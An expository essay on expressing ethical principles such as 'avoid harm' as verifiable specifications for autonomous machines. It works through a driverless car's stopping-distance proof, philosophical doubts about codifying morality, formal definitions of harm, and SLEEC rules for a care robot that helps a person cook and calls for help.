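# Ethical Principles as System Specifications, and What Verification Can Prove About Uncontrolled Actors

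## Requirements, specifications and proofs

A specification is a statement about a system's behaviour, precise enough that any given behaviour either satisfies it or violates it. Engineers check designs against specifications, using mathematical proof for some of the software in aircraft, trains and microchips. Ethics, law and social custom also place demands on machines and their makers, such as avoiding harm or taking reasonable care. Demands that come from these sources, rather than from the machine's task, are normative requirements. People wrote most of them in ordinary language for other people to interpret. Researchers in computer science, robotics and law are now trying to restate them as specifications and to prove that machines comply. Most of this work concerns driverless cars, and a smaller share concerns care robots and unmanned aircraft. All these machines operate among uncontrolled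 actors, meaning people, animals, vehicles and natural processes that affect the outcome but that the designer cannot command.

The ethical demands appear in several well-known documents. Principle 1.2 of the Association for Computing Machinery's current code of ethics (ACM, 2018) is "Avoid harm", and the code defines harm as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". IEEE 7000, an engineering standard published in 2021, sets out a process by which a design team collects the values of the people a system will affect and carries them into its requirements. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence in 2021, and the OECD countries agreed a shorter list of principles in 2019. Both texts cover human rights, safety, transparency and accountability. None of the four documents specifies anything as concrete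 as a braking distance, and the ACM code states that it is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

For a long time, people who verify software could mostly ignore ethics and law, because designers dealt with both before verification began. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) argues that autonomy changes this. Once a machine makes its own decisions, whether it acts legally and ethically depends on how it behaves while running, so someone has to turn legal and ethical principles into requirements on behaviour that can be tested or proved. Whether this is possible for every principle is disputed.

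### A car, a street and a row of parked cars

A driverless car is travelling along a street with a 50 km/h limit and cars parked along the kerb. An adult, a child or a dog may step out from between two parked cars. The obvious requirement is that the driverless car hits nobody.

That sentence is about the street, which the software does not directly control. The British software engineer Michael Jackson based a theory of requirements on this distinction between a machine and its surroundings. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes the two as meeting only in shared phenomena, the events and states that belong to both. In the car, these are the detector's reports and the commands to the brakes and motor. A child crouching behind a van is part of the world, but the machine has no information about the child until the detector reports something. A requirement is a condition that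 people want to hold in the world. A specification, in Jackson's sense, mentions only shared phenomena, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything further about streets or children. "Brake when the detector reports an object within *d* metres" is a specification, but "Brake before a child steps out" is not, because it refers to the future and to something the machine cannot sense.

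Something has to connect the two. Pamela Zave and Jackson gave the connection its standard form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997):

K, S ⊢ R

Here R is the set of requirements, S is the specification, and K is the domain knowledge, meaning statements about the surroundings that are true whatever the machine does. (Other writers use D or E for K.) The symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from K and S together. For the street, with illustrative numbers, the three might be as follows.

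- R: The car never hits a person or an animal.
- S: Whenever the detector reports an object in the car's path within 21 metres, the software commands full braking within 0.2 seconds and holds it until the car is at rest and the path is clear. It never commands a speed above 50 km/h.
- K1: No person or animal enters the path less than 21 metres ahead of the moving car, or moves towards the car once there.
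- K2: The detector reports anything in the path within 21 metres, and takes at most 0.3 seconds to do so.
- K3: The car never exceeds the commanded speed, and under full braking it loses at least 7 metres per second of speed every second until it stops.

In the proof, anyone the car could hit is already in the path when the gap is 21 metres, by K1. Full braking begins at most 0.5 seconds later, by K2 and S. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car covers 6.9 metres in that time. It then needs *v*²/2*a* = 13.9²/14, or 13.8 metres, to stop. The total is 20.7 metres, so the car stops 30 centimetres short of the person, and a slower car stops sooner. But if a child steps out 12 metres ahead, contrary to K1, the car with the same delays is still doing about 40 km/h when it reaches the child, even though the software has satisfied S throughout.

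Each statement in K is an environment assumption, meaning that it describes the world outside the system and the proof depends on it. Some of these assumptions are safer to rely on than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes properties that hold by natural law, hypotheses that usually hold, and expectations, which prescribe how people or devices should behave but which the machine cannot enforce. The formula *v*²/2*a* is a law of motion. That the road grips well enough for 7 metres per second squared is a hypothesis, and rain can make it false. K1 is an expectation. Adults may meet it if somebody puts up a sign or a railing, but a dog cannot be relied on to do so.

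Designers can sometimes weaken an assumption about the environment by requiring more of the machine. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives the example of a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions. It prevents collisions only if drivers obey the law and their cars work. Steel walls that rise from the road on red would remove the need for obedience, but the system would still need electric power. On the parked-car street, an easier change is to lower the car's speed. At 30 km/h the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 9.1 metres, so K1 need only exclude people who step out closer than that.

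Zave and Jackson set five conditions for finished requirements work, which *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) reproduces in full. One is a proof of R, and another is a proof that K and S do not contradict each other. Suppose K also included the statement that cars on this street never stop between junctions. When a child steps out, K and S would imply that the car both stops and does not stop, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including "the car hits nobody". Two further conditions require people to check informally that K is true and that R expresses everything the customer wants. The last check is awkward for a normative requirement, because the person stepping into the road is usually not the customer.

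### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, satisfies its specification. Validation means showing that the specification and the system are what people need. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) divides each into two checks. Verification checks that the program satisfies the specification (S), and that S delivers the requirements (R) if the assumed facts about the world (K) hold. Validation checks that the engineers have found all the relevant requirements and all the relevant facts about the world. For example, the software for a door that opens with a password may work as specified in an office but fail in a care home, where residents who cannot remember their passwords share them.

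A system can therefore be perfectly verified and still fail validation. The ACM describes a book-reading app that can enlarge its text for people with poor sight but shows the instructions for doing so in a tiny font. The ACM considers the app an ethical failure, even though it meets the technical requirement.

R for the street also needs validating. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a San Francisco father's account of a robotaxi that stopped within 13 feet, or 4 metres, of his two-year-old daughter after she fell on a crosswalk. Waymo, the operator, maintains that the car would not have hit her. The car met the requirement "the car never hits a person", and the father does not allege otherwise. His complaint implies a requirement that includes a safety margin. Leahy and colleagues give an example of one, "if you see a pedestrian, stop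 at least ten feet away", and under that wording a difference of about three feet could decide whether the car passed.

### Three ways to check a machine

Testing runs the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and looks for violations. It exercises real code and can reveal that an assumption used in a proof is false. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports driving-simulator tests of almost exactly the car described here, with an image-recognition model that detects pedestrians and a simple braking controller. With weather and clothing held fixed, the detector found adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, so K2 was false for children. Making the car brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% reduced collisions with children from every run to 2 runs in 25. This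 result also shows the limit of testing, since 2 in 25 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%, and only for the kinds of scene simulated.

Theorem proving derives a statement from axioms by rules of logic, usually with a program that checks every step. The stopping-distance argument is a small example, covering every speed up to 50 km/h and every distance from 21 metres upwards. These are infinitely many cases, so no series of tests could cover them all. People generally have to supply the main ideas of the proof, or at least state the theorem and the axioms, and a checked proof is only as informative as those statements. For example, a proof that assumes K2 applies only to a car whose detector detects children.

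Model checking is more mechanical than theorem proving. An engineer describes the system as a set of states with permitted moves between them, and a program explores every state the system can reach. If some sequence of moves breaks the specification, the program returns that sequence as a counterexample. Every added variable multiplies the number of states, so engineers usually check a simplified model. Theorem proving and model checking are the two main forms of formal verification.

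### Always, eventually and within *t*

Specifications for moving machines have to refer to time, and temporal logic provides notation for this. A run is one possible history of the system, given as a sequence of states. "Always *p*", written □*p*, holds if *p* is true in every state of the run. "Eventually *p*", written ◇*p*, holds if *p* is true now or in some later state, however late. "Within *t*", written ◇≤*t* *p*, holds if *p* is true now or in some state no more than time *t* later. The braking rule in S becomes □(report → ◇≤0.2 brake), meaning that whenever the detector reports an object within 21 metres, the brake command follows within 0.2 seconds. Jackson held that every specification should reduce to rules of this form, "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t", together with prohibitions, "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur".

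The difference between the operators shows up in a model small enough to check by hand. The car starts in Cruise.

| State | Car | In the path within 21 m | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | driving | nobody | Cruise, Report |
| Report | driving, brakes not yet on | somebody | Brake |
| Brake | braking | somebody, or they have just left | Wait, Clear |
| Wait | at rest | somebody | Wait, Clear |
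| Clear | at rest | nobody | Cruise |
| Hit | collision | somebody | Hit |

Checking "always not Hit" means listing the states the car can reach. Cruise leads to itself and to Report, Report to Brake, Brake to Wait and Clear, and Clear back to Cruise. No other states are reachable, so Hit never occurs and the property holds on every run. The deadline "whenever the car enters Report, it is at rest within 2.5 seconds" also holds, because K2 and S allow half a second in Report and K3 allows just under two seconds in Brake.

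The property "whenever the car is at rest, it eventually drives on" does not hold. The counterexample is the run Cruise, Report, Brake, Wait, with Wait repeating forever because somebody stands in the road and never leaves. The property would hold if an engineer added the assumption that everyone eventually leaves. It is worth including because a car that never pulls away from the kerb also satisfies "always not Hit".

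### What kind of truth a result has

Some results hold whatever pedestrians do, because they concern only the machine. For example, if the software is correct, the brake command follows the detector's report within 0.2 seconds.

"The car hits nobody" depends on an easily overlooked assumption, K1, that nobody steps out closer than 21 metres. Because of K1, the table has no transition from Cruise to Hit. If that transition is added, a model checker returns a two-state counterexample.

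A third sort of result holds with a stated probability. Suppose that on each passage of the street there is an independent one-in-a-million chance that somebody steps out too close, and that the rest of K holds. The probability that the car gets through 10,000 passages without hitting anybody is then at least 99%. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption about people, and someone has to measure it. Van Lamsweerde notes that deriving a specification becomes much more complicated when the requirement has the form "in at least X% of the cases", and that engineers have few tools for it. Yet safety targets for cars often take this form. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways, and point out that confirming such a figure from real traffic would mean running unverified cars on public roads for a long time.

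## Whether ethical principles can be written as exact rules

The requirements on the parked-car street could be stated as distances, speeds and times. A principle such as "avoid harm" mentions none of these, and several philosophers have given reasons to doubt that anyone could restate it in those terms without losing part of its meaning. Together, their reasons form an argument with two premises.

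- P1: Whether an action is morally acceptable depends on features of the situation that no finite list exhausts.
- P2: A specification is a finite list of conditions, fixed before the situations arise.
- Conclusion: No specification captures a moral principle, in the sense that all acceptable behaviour satisfies it and all unacceptable behaviour violates it.

### Why the list might never end

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing supported P1 with the example of a traffic light. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but "what if by some fault both appear together?" Stopping is probably safest, though it may cause difficulty later. Turing thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. This is a problem for a verifier, which needs the rules in writing, but Turing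 did not think it counted against intelligent machines, because natural laws may govern everything a person or a machine does even if no complete list of rules for good conduct exists.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why general words leave some cases unsettled. If a rule forbids vehicles in a park, the word "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning that includes a family car, and a penumbra of doubtful cases, such as a bicycle or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of language open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he traced it to two human limitations. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully settled their aims. They wanted a quiet park, but had not considered how much quiet they would give up for children who enjoy toy cars. A longer definition of "vehicle" would not answer that question. Hart's critic Lon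 Fuller argued in 1958 that even the core can be doubtful, and asked whether the rule would forbid veterans to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial.

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) extends the point to morality as a whole. McDowell held that however carefully people wrote down what a good person knows, they would meet cases in which applying the code mechanically struck them as wrong, and not because they had changed their minds. Much of his paper answers the objection that consistent judgement must follow some rule a person could state. Drawing on Wittgenstein, he replies that even continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 depends on training and shared reactions, which no formula can replace. This reply defends P1 against the objection but does not prove P1.

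Jonathan Dancy's particularism offers a more direct argument. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy held that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. A pedestrian's wave is usually a reason for a car to go ahead, but it is a reason to stop if the pedestrian is waving for help. If every morally relevant feature behaves like this, a rule that attaches a fixed verdict to any of them will sometimes be wrong.

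### Testing the premises

Infinite variety is not enough to establish P1, since the stopping-distance proof covered infinitely many speeds and distances with one formula. P1 needs the stronger claim that moral cases follow no pattern that anyone could state. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000) that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and apply them to new cases, which would be hard to explain if the cases shared no pattern. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, in *Principled Ethics* (2006), pointed out that a rule can list its own defeaters, meaning conditions under which it stops applying or gives way to another response. "Go when a pedestrian waves you on, unless the wave is a call for help" takes account of Dancy's point and is still a rule. These replies make it credible that a complete code exists, but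 they give much less reason to think that anyone could write it out.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reply to P2. It accepts that designers cannot anticipate people's ethical preferences, and proposes that machines collect and revise these preferences while running. For example, the acceptable disturbance to wildlife from an environmental monitoring drone may depend on the season, the location and the feelings of nearby communities. Designers would write "meta-requirements" for how the drone acquires preferences and detects conflicts between them, while law and safety rules would stay fixed as a "hard-ethics envelope" around its choices. A verifier could then prove that the drone consults the current limits before each flight, but this proof would not show whether those limits are acceptable. The method also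 suits people who deal with the machine repeatedly better than it suits wildlife or a stranger who steps off a kerb.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion denies only a perfect match between specification and principle. Let A be the set of acceptable behaviours and B the set of behaviours that satisfy the specification. The argument shows that A ≠ B, but engineers can use a specification when only one of these holds:

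- A ⊆ B: the specification is a necessary condition. Every violation is unacceptable, though some behaviour that passes may be unacceptable too.
- B ⊆ A: the specification is a sufficient condition. Everything that passes is acceptable, though the specification also forbids some acceptable behaviour.

The rule "Never accelerate towards a person who is in the path" is plausibly a necessary condition for a robotaxi to behave ethically. A car could satisfy this rule and still block an ambulance, so proving that it does would show only that it avoids one kind of wrong. The hard-ethics envelope that Autili and colleagues describe works the same way. A particularist can look for exceptions even to a necessary condition, but there are fewer to find when a machine has a narrow task. Sufficient conditions are easy to find where doing nothing is always acceptable. For example, a robot lawnmower can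 switch itself off whenever anything comes near, because the only consequence is that less grass gets mown.

Someone still has to work out the conditions, and Henry Richardson's "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990) describes how. Richardson objects to two familiar accounts because people who deduce a verdict from a norm as from an axiom cannot reach one when two norms conflict, and people who weigh norms by intuition cannot give reasons that others can examine. In his own account, people narrow a norm by adding clauses about who, what, when, where, why or how. These clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and any act that fulfils the narrower norm must also fulfil the original.

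The norm that drivers should give pedestrians enough room could be narrowed to "leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a pedestrian at up to 50 km/h", or to a rule that requires 2 metres. Neither follows logically from "enough". According to Richardson, people justify a narrowing by how well it fits with the other norms they accept on reflection, and they may narrow the norm again when a new case turns up. He called this process specification, but unlike an engineer's specification, a narrowed norm may still be vague. An engineer's specification can be the last step of such a process. The judgement is then made before the proof, and proving that a system meets the specification does not help justify that judgement.

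### Whether a street is a limited domain

The reply from necessary conditions works best for a machine in a limited domain, and a public street is only partly limited. A car can do little besides steer, brake, accelerate, signal and sound its horn, and the quantities that matter most for injury are speed, distance and time. But the designer cannot control who comes onto the road or why. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, a crowd may surround the car, or someone may block both lanes to protect an injured dog.

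Some exact rules cover even objects that nobody foresaw. "Do not hit anything taller than 20 centimetres" applies equally to a child, a deer and a fallen branch. Exact rules are harder to write when the right response depends on what an object is or what a person intends. A car should brake hard for a child, but braking hard for an empty cardboard box may be wrong if a lorry is close behind. The car should wait if a person has fallen in front of it, but it may need to protect its passengers by backing away if a person at the same distance is attacking it.

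A street is therefore probably a limited enough setting for exact rules to state conditions that a car's movement must meet, but not to define acceptable driving in full. Traffic law covers much of the rest with words such as "careful" and "reasonable", which have the open texture that Hart described.

### "Always not harm"

The ACM principle "Avoid harm" is a good test case because it is short and hardly anyone rejects it. The obvious first attempt to write it in temporal logic is □¬harm, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not".

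An engineer must first decide what counts as harm. The ACM code gives an explicitly non-exhaustive list of examples, including injury and damage to property. Khan and Prithula (2026) write in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* that no agreed list of harms exists, and they offer a taxonomy designed to be expanded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which proves safety theorems about an AI system that makes predictions, leaves the designer to specify harm as an event that either occurs or does not.

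Suppose the engineer defines harm as physical injury. If the formula forbids every injury on the street, a cyclist who falls and is hurt with no car nearby makes it false, so no machine could guarantee it. If it forbids only injuries the machine actively causes, a care robot that fails to call a nurse while a patient chokes still satisfies it. To count the robot's failure as a violation without blaming a distant car for the cyclist's fall, the engineer needs an account of when an omission causes harm.

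Risk raises a separate difficulty, because every journey carries some probability of injury, so a car that had to guarantee □¬harm could never set out. A limit on the probability of harm is achievable, but it misses a distinction that many people care about. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% survive again. The two treatments are equivalent under a limit on the death rate, but treatment 1 kills nobody, whereas under treatment 2, 10% of patients die who would have recovered untreated.

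The formula also cannot settle trade-offs. If every available action injures somebody, □¬harm rules them all out and does not identify the least bad, which is why some researchers rank duties instead. The ACM code is less strict than the formula, since it allows intentional harm when those responsible ensure that it is ethically justified.

Finally, harm is judged against a baseline, which □¬harm does not specify. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the baseline is silence, and the system withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a threshold α. If the probability of harm is 1 in 1,000 with silence and 2 in 1,000 with an answer, the log-odds rise by about 0.69. The method assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and the paper acknowledges that a system which acts needs a conservative default action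 in place of silence. For a car, the natural candidate is stopping, which is dangerous on a level crossing or in a motorway lane.

### A causal definition, and a car that hits a fence

Philosophers most often take the baseline to be what would have happened otherwise. On this counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two objections. In the first, a military drone bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants a rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so the account implies that the drone did not harm them. In the second, Batman decides to keep his golf clubs when he might have given them to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him.

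Their own definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome for the person, and each outcome has a utility *u* between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The modeller also sets a default utility *d*, the level the person could expect in the context. An action harms the person if two conditions hold, and strictly harms the person if a third also holds.

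- H1: The actual outcome is worse than the default, *u* < *d*.
- H2: Taking this action rather than some alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: The outcome that would really have followed from that alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

H2 uses "caused" in a technical sense. To test for causation, the modeller switches the action to the alternative and may hold other variables at their actual values. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb came first. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. The case of Robin's golf clubs does not meet H1, because Robin had no reason to expect them and *d* is the utility of not having them.

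Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a driverless car. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead on a highway and will hit it within 8 seconds, but Bob, the human driver, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob much less severely than hitting the vehicle would have. Let *u* be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the vehicle, and let *d* be 1.

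H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. H2 compares steering into the fence with doing nothing. The car did not hit the stationary vehicle. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the steering, the car hits neither the fence nor the vehicle, and Bob is unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused an injury rather than no injury, so the car harmed Bob. For H3, the modeller holds nothing fixed. Without the steering, the car hits the vehicle and the utility is 0, which is worse than 0.5. H3 therefore fails, so the harm is not strict, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to cause it.

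Bob disagrees, claiming that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt. If the model includes alerting as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, the alternative has utility 1, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The result also depends on the default. If *d* is 0.5, on the view that a person in Bob's position could expect no better than a minor injury, H1 fails and the car did not harm him at all.

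| Default utility *d* | Options in the model | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do nothing, hit the fence | yes | no |
| 1 | do nothing, hit the fence, alert Bob | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | either set | no | no |

Once someone has chosen the utilities, the default and the options, the definition is exact enough for a computer to apply. Beckers and colleagues claim only that it shows where the disagreement with Bob lies, not that it settles the dispute. A proof that "the car never strictly harms its passenger" would hold only for the choices in one row of the table.

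### Objections to the definition

Holding facts fixed can produce situations that could never have happened. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who watches a drowning soldier. If the officer attempts a rescue, a first enemy sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he does not, a second will. He stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire and suppose that the officer swims out, the soldier survives. By H2, the officer's inaction therefore harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could do would have saved him. In an expanded version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a simpler case of this kind and set it aside as an unsolved problem about causation in general.

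Another of Richens and colleagues' cases concerns omissions. Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and a thief robs Bob but would have left him alone if he had been holding a club. If the default is that Bob is not robbed, the definition implies that Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues accept this result. They reply that harm in their sense is morally neutral and that a forest fire can cause it as well as a person can, so the verdict implies no blame. The reply is consistent, but it makes the definition less suitable as a translation of the ACM principle. That principle mainly concerns consequences that are significant and unjust, and H1 to H3 contain no test of justice.

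Richens and colleagues propose a definition that uses a default action instead of a default utility. They define the harm of an action as the expected loss of utility compared with the default action, counting only the cases in which the person ends up worse off. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 has a harm of 0.1. Beckers and colleagues object that the default action itself can then never count as harmful. If a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the natural default is that same medicine, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a baseline and doesn't imply moral approval. Either way, an engineer has to choose a default before applying the definition.

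Rankings can even become circular when the baseline changes between comparisons. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics in a hypothetical example about latent tuberculosis. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between 2/3 and 5/6 do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a new option benefited at least as many patients as it harmed could end up with a treatment that harms most patients, compared with doing nothing. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking options by expected utility, which cannot produce a circular ranking. But expected utility does not distinguish Richens and colleagues' two treatments, since both save 80% of patients. Comparing every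 option with one fixed baseline would also prevent circularity, because each option would have a single score, but the designer would still have to defend the choice of baseline.

Computation is a further obstacle. Beckers and colleagues say that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, though they expect many useful models to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Richens and colleagues doubt this, since even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes. The same doubt applies to driving, since a car's steering and speed are also continuous.

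Philosophers have not agreed on any of these accounts. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* rejects both the counterfactual and the causal accounts in favour of one based on negative influence on well-being. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a causal account with a historical baseline. Alastair Norcross holds that there are no fundamental facts about which acts harm, and that context sets the standard of comparison. *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes his view, but if Norcross is right, an engineer who sets *d* partly determines whether the verdict is true.

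### Who makes the remaining choices

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that AI developers are well placed to make such choices. He was responding to at least 84 statements of AI ethics, many of which had converged on principles resembling those of medicine. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have legal duties to put the patient first. They also have professional norms developed over centuries, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and boards that can punish misconduct. Mittelstadt finds AI development weak in all these respects. He describes the ACM and IEEE codes as comparatively short and theoretical, with few specific norms of behaviour.

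He also argues that people can reasonably and sincerely understand words such as "fairness" and "dignity" in different ways, and that their disagreement appears only when somebody turns the word into a requirement. Requirements cannot be deduced from principles, so each step towards detail involves a new moral decision. Wide agreement on "avoid harm" therefore does not justify any particular value of *d*.

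This claim is weaker than the argument from P1 and P2. Mittelstadt allows that exact requirements are possible and asks who has the standing to choose them. Designers of driverless cars can also draw on more institutions than AI developers in general, including statutes, licensing and courts that decide what careful drivers do.

Defenders of principles reply that his objection calls for more specification. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) follow Richardson in taking this approach, narrowing seven principles into requirements for chatbots that talk to users in a caring way. For instance, when a user is in acute physical danger, the chatbot should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and give emergency contacts. A computer can check whether a reply contains an emergency number, but "plainly" is still open-textured. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that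 such specification is not deduction, and describe their framework as a governance instrument rather than a decision procedure. They also argue that no list of vulnerable groups can be complete, which is P1 applied to protection from harm.

Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, want software engineers to look beyond principles. They reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents and found that some concepts, such as practical wisdom, are hard to express as requirements, rules or metrics. For teams that use AI to write code, they suggest automatically checking the constraints that a machine can test and referring the rest to a human. Software developers can usually wait for that person's answer, but Bob's car was 8 seconds from a collision and he needed 10 to take over. In a case like his, somebody has to decide before the journey begins.

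## Turning principles into rules that a computer can check

Researchers at several universities have developed a procedure for making such decisions in advance and writing them as rules. They call these SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into five stages.

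1. The team lists what the machine can sense and do.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Software checks the rules for faults such as contradictions.
4. Engineers build the rules into the machine.
5. A model checker or theorem prover compares a model of the machine with the rules.

If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one, and if nobody can solve the problem, the team should not deploy the machine.

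The running example is ALMI, a prototype home robot with wheels and an arm, which supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Its developers worked with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona to choose two tasks. The robot helps the person cook pasta and calls emergency support if there is a fire or the person is lying on the floor.

### From autonomy to a yes or no

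The list of capabilities in stage 1 matters because some capabilities raise ethical questions and others are needed to meet ethical demands. For example, a camera that can recognise a fall also films the person and any visitors, while a robot that can tell when somebody is unwell needs a way to fetch help to fulfil a duty of care. The list contains events, which happen at an instant (such as a fall or a phone call), and measures, which are values the robot can read at any time (such as whether the person is busy).

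In stage 2, the team starts from a principle such as respect for autonomy. No sensor detects autonomy, so the team chooses a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. For emergency calls, the proxy is the person's assent, which the robot's speech recognition records as true or false. Choosing a proxy narrows the principle in the way Richardson described.

The team then writes rules in a small formal language that non-programmers can read:

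when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *t* unless *defeater*

The condition, the time limit and the defeater are optional. The response either requires an event or forbids one for a stated time. A defeater may bring its own response; if it has none, the rule lapses. When a rule has several defeaters, the last one that is true prevails. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. A second defeater applies when the temperature is above 35°C. The drone then need do neither, even if a person is nearby, because such heat suggests a fire, and fighting the fire outweighs the privacy of bystanders.

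Three of ALMI's rules, with shortened names, are as follows. Events have capital letters and measures do not.

- R1: when MealTime then Remind within 10 minutes, unless occupied then RemindLater
- R2: when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes
- R3: when Fall then CallHelp within 4 minutes, unless (not assents) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes

The last part of R3 means that if the person does not assent, the robot must not call for the next four minutes.

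### A fall followed by a fire

Each of these rules looks reasonable alone, but R2 and R3 can contradict each other, for example when the person falls at noon and does not want anyone called.

| Time | Event | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The person falls and does not assent | R3 forbids a call until 12:04 |
| 12:01 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by 12:03 |
| 12:03 | R2's deadline arrives | The robot has broken R3 if it called, and breaks R2 if it did not |

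If the alarm sounded at 12:03 instead, the deadline would be 12:05, and the robot could obey both rules by calling in the last minute. The rules therefore clash if the alarm sounds within two minutes after the fall. (These times follow the published rule, although the accompanying prose describes the ban as lasting three minutes.)

Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. With the shorter ban, the robot always has at least a minute between the end of the ban and R2's deadline if the alarm follows the fall.

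Even with the shorter ban, the rules can conflict if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at noon, the robot has still not called 90 seconds later, and the person then falls and refuses help. The ban lasts until 12:02:30, but R2's deadline is 12:02. The robot can avoid this conflict by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, though neither rule requires it to. A further defeater could lift the ban if the smoke alarm has already sounded. Somebody would first have to decide that a fire takes priority over a refusal, and proofs about such priorities need their own methods.

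### People who cannot answer and people who refuse

R3 has another fault, which involves no other rule. An unconscious person cannot assent, so "not assents" is true, and R3 forbids the robot to call for four minutes. Nothing in R3 requires a call after that. The repair adds a measure of whether the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new capability. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a trained perception model to check for a reply. With both changes, the rule becomes:

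- R3′: when Fall then CallHelp within 4 minutes, unless ((not assents) and responsive) then not CallHelp within 1 minute

| Person after a fall | Under R3 | Under R3′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | call within 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |
| Refuses a call | no call for 4 minutes | no call for 1 minute |
| Is unconscious | no call for 4 minutes | call within 4 minutes |

The middle row shows a drawback of the repair. A refusal now forbids the robot to call for one minute instead of four, and after that the rules neither require nor forbid a call. A robot that called 61 seconds after a clear "no" would comply with R3′, but many people would say it had not respected the person's autonomy.

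The table also leaves out people who are awake but do not give a clear answer. Someone who replies "Where am I?" is responsive and has not assented, so R3′ treats the reply as a refusal. This matters especially for ALMI, whose users have cognitive impairments. An engineer could add a measure for confusion, but the robot would have to detect it reliably, and the team would have to decide how confused a person must be before a refusal stops counting.

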